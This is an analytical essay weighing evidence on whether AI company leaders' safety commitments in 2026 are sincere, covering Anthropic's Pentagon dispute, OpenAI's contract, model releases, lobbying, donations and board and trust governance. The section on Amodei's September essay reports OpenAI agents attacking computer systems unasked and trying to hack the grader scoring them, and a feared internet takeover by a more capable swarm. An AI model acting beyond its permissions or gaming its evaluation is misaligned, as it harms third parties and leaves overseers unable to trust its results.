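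By September the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described plans to move the rest within weeks. Anthropic's total revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, perhaps helped by Lin's decision in March to block most of the government's measures. But the loss Amodei could reasonably expect on February 26 is better evidence of his motives than the loss he suffered, because he had heard the threat two days earlier and could not have known that a judge would step in.

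The refusal also brought good publicity. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). At $20 a month, about 420,000 new subscribers would replace the contract's revenue, which was at most $100 million a year. Replacing the threatened $3 billion would take 12.5 million. Publicity could therefore easily have made up for the lost contract, but it was unlikely to make up for the larger loss. In October Anthropic was still warning investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, Nolan reported.

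This refusal is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue and political favour for a principle. It suggests that money isn't their only motive. It is also some evidence against a desire for control, because Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce its limits technically. But the refusal doesn't reveal whether the leaders wanted to do good, acted out of pride, or needed to keep employees who joined because of the company's principles.

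It is also weak evidence about whether Anthropic would slow down, because losing a customer costs money but doesn't put a rival's model ahead. On February 24, the day Hegseth made his threat, Anthropic published the safety policy without its old promise to pause. Anthropic was apparently ready to risk billions of dollars that week, but no longer willing to promise that it would risk falling behind its rivals.

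(Amodei also says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, that was another real sacrifice. But it kept Claude away from Chinese competitors too, so it fits distrust of rivals as well as concern for democracy.)

### OpenAI takes the contract

On the evening of February 26, Altman wrote to his staff that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. The next day he said publicly that he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought "they really do care about safety", according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). That night, hours after Hegseth's announcement, he said OpenAI had its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

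Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman had publicly stood with Anthropic while privately negotiating for the same contract. Marantz is right about the timing, but Altman didn't hide the talks from his staff. In his memo to them, which Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) published before the deal, he said he was looking for one. Altman could consistently support Anthropic's limits while pursuing its customer if OpenAI's contract had the same limits, but it is much less clear whether it did.

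Under the key clauses published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, whereas Anthropic's limit applied whatever the law required. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) complained that the company offered no proof.

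OpenAI replies that its protections are stronger because they do not depend on the contract alone. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI controls, and its own security-cleared staff stay involved. It also says that the contract refers to the laws as they stand now, so the Pentagon can't get around the contract's limits by loosening its policies later. The technical argument is good, since Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to obey its terms. But it also makes the Pentagon's position look odd, because officials who feared that Anthropic might interfere with their systems accepted a supplier that says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety controls.

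After employees and outsiders objected, Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses data bought from companies, and excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA from the deal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this a significant improvement but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons.

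The amendment covers much of what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance. According to The Decoder, Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He later apologised for the memo's tone. If his account is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI on Monday something close to what it had refused Anthropic the week before, which suggests that the dispute was about more than the contract's wording.

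Altman said he was trying to calm the dispute. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, which a leader who wanted only to hurt Anthropic would not have done. But signing quickly is also consistent with wanting the revenue. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School argued that the other companies should have "closed ranks" with Anthropic. Altman could have refused to sign until the Pentagon withdrew its threat, which would have been much stronger evidence of his motives than a memo about shared red lines. Musk's company had already accepted "all lawful purposes", according to Axios, and Musk does not seem to have asked for limits of his own.

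### Models held back by choice

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April is the clearest case in 2026 of a company holding back a finished model without a government order. Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page document on the model, the first time it had published such a document without putting the model on sale. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers could use them.

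The general public waited about two months, until June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's view less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were good enough. The two months gave defenders time to repair software and Anthropic time to build the filters, as a useful delay should, so the quick reversal doesn't prove that the original fear was fake.

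The revenue Anthropic gave up by delaying is hard to estimate. Mythos Preview cost its users $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they sent and $125 for every million it produced, while Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic therefore earned more on each token from fewer customers. It may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, in which case it gave up less by restricting the model than it would have with chips to spare. When it released Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until supply caught up with demand.

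Mythos also helped Anthropic politically. Before the launch, Anthropic briefed senior officials and offered national security customers free help securing critical software. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump had banned the company, Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". News reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun using the model. The decision therefore fits a fear of cyberattacks, a shortage of chips, a wish to repair relations with Washington, and the marketing motive that Altman alleged. The fear was probably real, because Anthropic spent resources finding and fixing flaws, but nobody outside the company can say how much revenue it gave up.

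Anthropic has kept this arrangement for its newer models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was open to everyone in September while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers the newest version on similar terms. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic said it aimed to broaden access. Limiting access is a sensible way to sell a dangerous product, and it costs much less than withholding the model entirely. OpenAI has also run a scheme for vetted security specialists since February 2026, though mainly to loosen restrictions for them.

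Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted models because the government told or asked them to. These restrictions may have cost as much as a voluntary delay, but they show only that the companies obey, or want to stay on good terms with, a government that can hurt them. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption and restored access once officials allowed it. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 after a government request.

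### What they asked lawmakers for

A leader who says he can't slow down alone should welcome rules that bind his rivals too. California's SB 1047 was an early test of this in 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and that the federal government should handle such risks. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

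Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from suing before any harm had happened. After California's legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Musk wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

Amodei later explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had been wary of early regulation because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a law might have missed them and created pointless paperwork. The argument is reasonable, but a company that simply disliked regulation would use it too. Musk's support for the bill is modest evidence of sincere concern, because the bill would have covered xAI. But xAI was then far behind OpenAI and had more to gain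 from anything that slowed the leaders.

The companies found it easier to support the laws that followed, which mostly require disclosure. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, writing that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI instead asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European rules. Both companies welcomed New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it that December, while asking for a national law. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as SB 315 in Illinois. Anthropic already published most of what these laws require, so it gave up little by supporting them.

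| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) | Federal override of state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Asked for it |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Signed | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws |
| Google | Opposed | Signed, with reservations | Asked for it |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Reportedly lobbied for it |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the safety chapter | No clear public position |

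Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI called parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta and xAI objected publicly, but TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken the Act while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. OpenAI had told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. It could reply that this was true of GPT-3, and that supporting regulation doesn't mean supporting every draft.

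AI companies commonly complain that fifty different state laws would be unworkable, and their positions on federal override are a better test of whether that is their real objection. A company that objected only to the number of laws would ask Congress for a single strong one. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership with the government, which would have left it with fewer binding rules. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei had called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a national transparency standard instead.

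Altman's position moved in the same direction as his company's. In 2023 he suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may sincerely have become more worried about losing to China, but by then OpenAI also had much more to lose from a licensing agency. Marantz describes "please regulate me" as an early sales pitch that was particularly good for recruiting researchers. The change doesn't prove that it was only a sales pitch, but it makes Altman's 2023 testimony weak evidence of what regulation he would accept.

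Amodei has moved the other way and now wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. This is the most demanding law that any of the seven leaders has backed in such detail, and it would bind Anthropic as tightly as anyone. His support is good evidence that he isn't simply trying to avoid regulation, but weaker evidence that he isn't seeking an advantage, since Anthropic already does much of this testing and a newcomer might struggle to pay for it.

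### Political money

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., which supports Trump | $25 million in 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025, with the same again promised for 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 |
| Meta | Its own political groups, mainly for state elections | About $65 million by February 2026 |
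| Musk | Groups supporting Trump and other Republicans | About $290 million in the 2024 campaign |
| Altman | Trump's 2025 inauguration fund | $1 million |

Donors kept giving as the November 2026 elections approached, so the final totals will be higher.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its main backers were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it said it raised $125 million in 2025. The group wants a light national standard in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI welcomed the act while Brockman was helping to fund the campaign against Bores. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI isn't responsible for everything he does with it. But he runs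 most of OpenAI from day to day, so his donations are probably a better guide to how the company will behave than its press statements about state laws.

Public First Action supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes stripping states of their powers. A group connected to it spent about $450,000 supporting Bores. Anthropic made its donation two weeks before Trump banned the company, when a more cautious business might have avoided annoying him. Amodei claimed in his leaked memo that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump, but officials said the dispute was about military control. Nobody has shown that Brockman's gifts helped OpenAI win the Pentagon's business, and OpenAI's models were already on the military's unclassified systems.

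These sums are small for the people and companies that gave them. The $75 million that Greg Brockman and his wife have given or promised is about 0.25% of his stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's $20 million was about nine hours of its revenue at the time. The gifts are therefore poor evidence of sacrifice, but they do indicate which policies the donors want. Anthropic paid to elect people who would regulate it, which fits both a sincere wish for safety and a hope that regulation would suit it better than its rivals. Brockman paid to elect people who would put fewer limits on OpenAI. He told WIRED that his donations serve OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. He may well believe this, since someone who is sure that his own company should build superintelligence would see most limits on it as bad for everybody. But the gifts would also protect his fortune.

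Musk's donations are the hardest to interpret because he would have had reasons to give even without xAI. He gave far more than the others, but he also owned a rocket company with large government contracts and had strong opinions about immigration and free speech.

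## Can boards and charters overrule the leaders?

In nearly all of these disputes, whoever made the safety decisions also had money, votes or a reputation at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give people without a stake the power to stop their leaders. A delay that lowered Anthropic's share price could cost each founder billions of dollars, while a director with no shares would lose nothing and so should find it easier to ask whether the model is safe.

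To overrule a company's leaders, a director has to be independent of them, find out about the danger, have the legal power to act, and be able to use that power without wrecking the company. If each of these four conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41% of the time. In 2023 OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it could not keep the staff if he left.

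### The board fires Altman

A non-profit board then controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders: Toner; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

In October 2023, Altman quarrelled with Toner over *Decoding Intentions*, her paper comparing OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. The New York Times reported that he told colleagues he had reprimanded her because criticism from a director could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic work. According to the New Yorker, some directors came to believe that Altman had then tried to remove her by misrepresenting the directors' views to one another. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he had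 been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board.

Sutskever was meanwhile building a much broader case, writing a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* quotes the first page of the Altman memo, where Sutskever accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever had already told the outside directors this, and he said that either D'Angelo or all three of them had asked him for supporting screenshots.

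On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Investors immediately pressed for Altman's return. Employees had money at stake too, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The purchase was reportedly worth around $1 billion, or about $1.3 million per employee, and Altman's removal put it in doubt. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go, as Fortune (2026)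 recounts, and Sutskever signed it too. Late on November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed.

Nobody can say how many employees signed for the money, because many of them also liked Altman, they could see their colleagues signing, and the board would not tell them what he had done. Even a much better prepared board would probably have had to give in once Microsoft made its offer. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't stop him from taking the staff to a company with plenty of computing power and no non-profit in charge, so even a director who cared only about safety might have preferred to have him back.

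Altman had often cited the board's power to fire him as a reason to trust OpenAI. After that week, the same assurance from any chief executive with a loyal staff and a rich partner deserved much less weight.

### What the testimony changed

At first, many people speculated that the directors had acted because of a dangerous research breakthrough. Later testimony suggests that they had lost trust in Altman more generally and over a longer period. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner told the court in May 2026 there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to Reuters, Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, so the row over Toner's paper can't have prompted the idea.

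In court, Sutskever confirmed what he had written about Altman and said he had backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. His change of sides now looks less like the retraction it seemed to be in 2023, when he publicly regretted his part in the firing.

Some of Sutskever's testimony helps Altman. He said that much of his evidence had come second-hand from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process. The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive, according to TMTPost's *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*. Sutskever said he was unhappy with the idea, and nothing came of it. The directors were considering the merger the day after they fired Altman, so they had probably not planned very far ahead.

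Altman disputes the directors' account. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes several times, and he replied that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. He has apologised for not handling their dispute with "more grace and care", and in 2025 he called the affair a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for the new board and concluded that it was caused by a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

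The firing therefore didn't directly test whether a board could block an unsafe release. That would be easier, since employees would presumably accept a month's delay more readily than the loss of their boss. But a board that can't fire the chief executive has little to threaten him with if he ignores its other orders.

The law professor Jesse Fried thinks the original structure was a mistake. He compares it in Fortune to Unilever's purchase of Ben & Jerry's, which left an independent board in charge of the ice cream company's social mission. When Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Fried objects that the directors could do as they liked however much it hurt Unilever, which could not easily remove them. For ice cream this is a serious objection. For superintelligence it is weaker, because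 a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who own no shares in OpenAI, and somebody has to be free to put their safety above the investors' losses. (Unilever eventually got its way by selling the Israeli business over the board's objections.)

### OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after months of negotiation with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest. Despite its minority stake, the foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them.

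The attorneys general also obtained terms on safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not what shareholders would earn. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own framework would allow the release. The committee's chairman, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't be a member of the board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

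On paper, this is the strongest check at any of the five companies. It is also a better tool than the board had in 2023, because the committee can stop one model without firing anybody.

The main weakness of OpenAI's new structure is that the foundation's board and the company's board overlap. When the structure began, Altman and every other foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Directors who had approved a launch at the company might therefore have to decide, as foundation directors, whether to overrule it. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board.

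The foundation also has a financial interest. At a valuation of $1 trillion, its stake would be worth about $260 billion, and it pays for its charitable work out of that stake. Its directors could sincerely believe that a delay would deprive sick people of medicine.

Kolter declined to tell AP in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it quietly fixes problems before launch or never objects. If it halted an important model, it would have to contend with many more employees than the board did in 2023, and their shares are worth far more.

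### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have no financial interest in the company so that they can balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. Trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

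When Anthropic filed its S-1, the trust had four members and one vacancy. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the members as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on controlling AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That could matter if the trustees had to choose between two technical experts who disagreed about a model.

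The trustees can't block a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to act through the directors they elect, who could order Amodei to hold a model back or replace him if he refused.

For part of 2026, even that was doubtful. Jay Kreps, one of the directors chosen by the trust, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), described the board. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie, so he would have won if the board had split along those lines over a dangerous model. The trust could have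 prevented this by filling the seat. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement, which could matter because the smallest majority on the full board of seven is four.

### The founders' share and the override

Before its public offering, Anthropic created a single "Class F" share for a company owned by its seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. It also determines who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. Any four founders can direct the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so Amodei needs only two others if his sister supports him. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders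 remaining.

Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company. After giving away 80% of their shares, they would own about 2% but keep their 50.1% of the votes. Owning so little makes it less likely that they want control to get richer, but it also means they could make a very costly decision and bear little of the loss.

Anthropic has never made the trust impossible to overrule. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, mentions a safeguard that would let a large majority of shareholders overrule it. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the details were secret and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. That objection was still reasonable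 in October 2026. A blogger called loops found no override in the company's charter, inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, and noted that Anthropic had not published that agreement.

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees, acting together, can now overrule the trust. Employees vote through "Class E" shares, which founders can't hold. These shares carry no right to profits and give votes only on limited matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

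Keeping the power to overrule the trust away from outside investors makes sense, because they might want to abolish the trust the first time it cost them money. But founders and employees also have a great deal of money at stake, and employees defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. If the trust's directors halted a model just before a competitor's launch, the founders and employees with the votes to overrule the trust would own shares that were losing value.

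The best argument for including employees is that they sometimes push for caution. Employees' threats to resign reportedly ended OpenAI's "countries plan", and their objections helped change its Pentagon contract. Many of Anthropic's staff also joined because they were worried about AI. An override that needs employees' consent is safer than one the founders could use alone, though it would be safer still if the employees held no shares.

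No public record shows Anthropic's board or trust overruling Amodei. The company's policy has required the board to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the directors presumably accepted the removal of the promise to pause. They may have agreed with the reasons, in which case their approval doesn't show whether they could overrule management if they disagreed.

### Alphabet, Meta and Musk's companies

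At the other three companies, control depends mostly on ordinary shareholder votes. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes. Pichai and the laboratory's leaders do not control the company, so Alphabet's management or board could stop a release that Kavukcuoglu wanted or insist on one he thought unsafe.

DeepMind tried to get more independence from Google. Google promised DeepMind an ethics board in 2014 but never published the members' names. DeepMind's leaders also spent years seeking a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control powerful AI, but Google turned them down, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. Hassabis evidently wanted some protection from DeepMind's owners but had too little bargaining power after the sale to get it. In early 2025, Brin told Google's AI staff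 that the final race to AGI was under way and recommended working 60 hours a week, according to the New York Times. Nothing suggests that the people with the most votes at Alphabet are more cautious than its scientists.

Meta has no comparable division of power. Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive, and with about 61% of the votes he can replace any director who opposes him. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn some decisions to remove posts, but it has no power over AI releases.

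Musk's position at SpaceX is similar. Before the company bought xAI, he held about 42% of its shares and 79% of its votes, according to regulatory filings. xAI was founded in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a duty to consider the public. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. xAI doesn't seem to have explained the change publicly.

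| Company | Who could block a release against the leader's wishes? | Has anyone done so? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | No public case. The old board fired Altman, but not over a release |
| Anthropic | The board, if the trust's directors stick together | No public case |
| Google DeepMind | Pichai or Alphabet's board, both ultimately subject to Page and Brin | No public case |
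| Meta | Nobody inside the company for long, because Zuckerberg can replace the directors | No public case |
| xAI | Nobody inside the company for long, because Musk controls SpaceX's votes | No public case |

Companies don't usually announce that a director stopped a launch, so there may be cases outsiders never heard about. But the clearest known example of anyone taking a profitable frontier model away from an unwilling developer is the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026, which came from a government rather than a board.

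### Does founder control protect safety?

Founders' main argument for special voting rights is that ordinary shareholders would punish caution. A leader who delayed a model for six months might lose his job to someone who promised not to delay. Anthropic's leaders wanted the Class F share to help insulate them from this pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The danger is real because a public company can quickly acquire impatient shareholders.

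At Anthropic, however, the trust already provided much of this protection. Outside shareholders could elect at most three of the board's seven members, so they could not have taken it over. The founders' extra votes mainly add control over those three seats and over shareholder proposals. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demands months before its founders had those votes, although it was then a private company with investors it had chosen.

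Meta shows that a founder who is free to ignore shareholders won't necessarily use that freedom to pursue safety. Its virtual-reality division has lost more than $70 billion since late 2020, and Zuckerberg kept funding it when many investors objected. He could have spent as much to make Meta the most careful AI developer in the world, but Meta got a D in the Future of Life Institute's index and refused to sign Europe's code of practice.

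Asking for such control is also weak evidence of good motives, because a founder who just liked power would ask for it too. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors evidently don't make founders give up much in exchange for this control.

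Suppose that a founder would hold back 60% of unsafe models, but that impatient shareholders, if they had the power, would force him to release half of those. Founder control then stops 60% of unsafe models, and shareholder control stops 30%. If the founder keeps control but an independent board catches half of the models he would have released, the two together stop 80%. With a reckless founder who would hold back only 10%, the board raises the total to 55%. Shielding a leader from shareholders can therefore help, but it doesn't replace having someone who can overrule him, which matters most when he is more reckless than people expected.

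Anthropic's trust will have its greatest power only after the founders have gone. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the Class F share lapses, which makes a takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. But Amodei has said that extremely powerful AI could arrive within a few years, and he and his co-founders will probably still be in charge then.

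## Was the 2026 call to slow down sincere?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research might soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI, which means slowing, but not halting, the growth of its capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

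The statement said that the world might need "the option to buy time", and that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so a leader could sign it without giving anything up, which makes his signature weak evidence of sincerity. The statement was probably more useful for showing employees of rival companies that they shared a worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing, and added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

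Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". According to Alexander, he probably lost millions of dollars in equity by leaving. His resignation is good evidence that he believed what he said, but we can learn little from it about the leaders who stayed.

### What Amodei proposed

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the grader scoring them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

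His plan had three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

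Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, which was to let outsiders watch what it was doing. The steps that would slow AI down depended on other companies and governments, so Anthropic had not promised to slow down by itself.

Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably within days. According to a comment that Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, attached to the July statement, Hassabis had already supported having the ability to slow down. Praising a plan commits these leaders to very little when its most demanding parts require everyone else to agree, but it does make opposing such an agreement later slightly more embarrassing for them.

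### Hype, distraction or capture?

Alexander summarises and rejects three commercial explanations that cynics have offered for the warnings. The first is hype, because an AI capable of killing everyone would also seem capable of routine work such as accounting. The second is distraction, because news coverage of extinction leaves less room for stories about plagiarism or water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which the big companies persuade the government that only they can be trusted with AI and so shut out smaller rivals.

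The hype explanation doesn't fit the September essay very well. Businesses want to buy agents that do what they are told, and Amodei described agents that attacked strangers. Those agents belonged to a competitor, but Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, and that similar though less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. The distraction explanation is weaker still, because Amodei also discussed cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption in the essay.

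The accusation of regulatory capture deserves more attention because powerful people believe it. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from California's SB 53.

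Amodei's reply is partly convincing. In a typical case of regulatory capture, established firms want rules that they can meet easily but that would ruin newcomers, such as a licence that takes years to get. A rule that exempts small companies instead puts the burden on the established firms. Limits on the most powerful models would also fall first on the companies that build them, and most newcomers already can't afford the computing power to compete. However, a start-up that grew quickly enough to threaten Anthropic would lose the exemption and have to follow the same rules with a smaller legal staff.

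Alexander makes three arguments against all of these theories. The first is that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried as the people inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about it. Alexander's second argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and his third is that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as a corporate plot.

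The argument about outside experts shows that the companies didn't invent the danger, but not why a particular leader talks about it, because a true warning can also be good for business. The argument from stupidity is better than it sounds, because anyone who tells the public that his product might kill them should expect protests, resignations and regulation. Anthropic got all three. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself, and that Coxon spoke to them.

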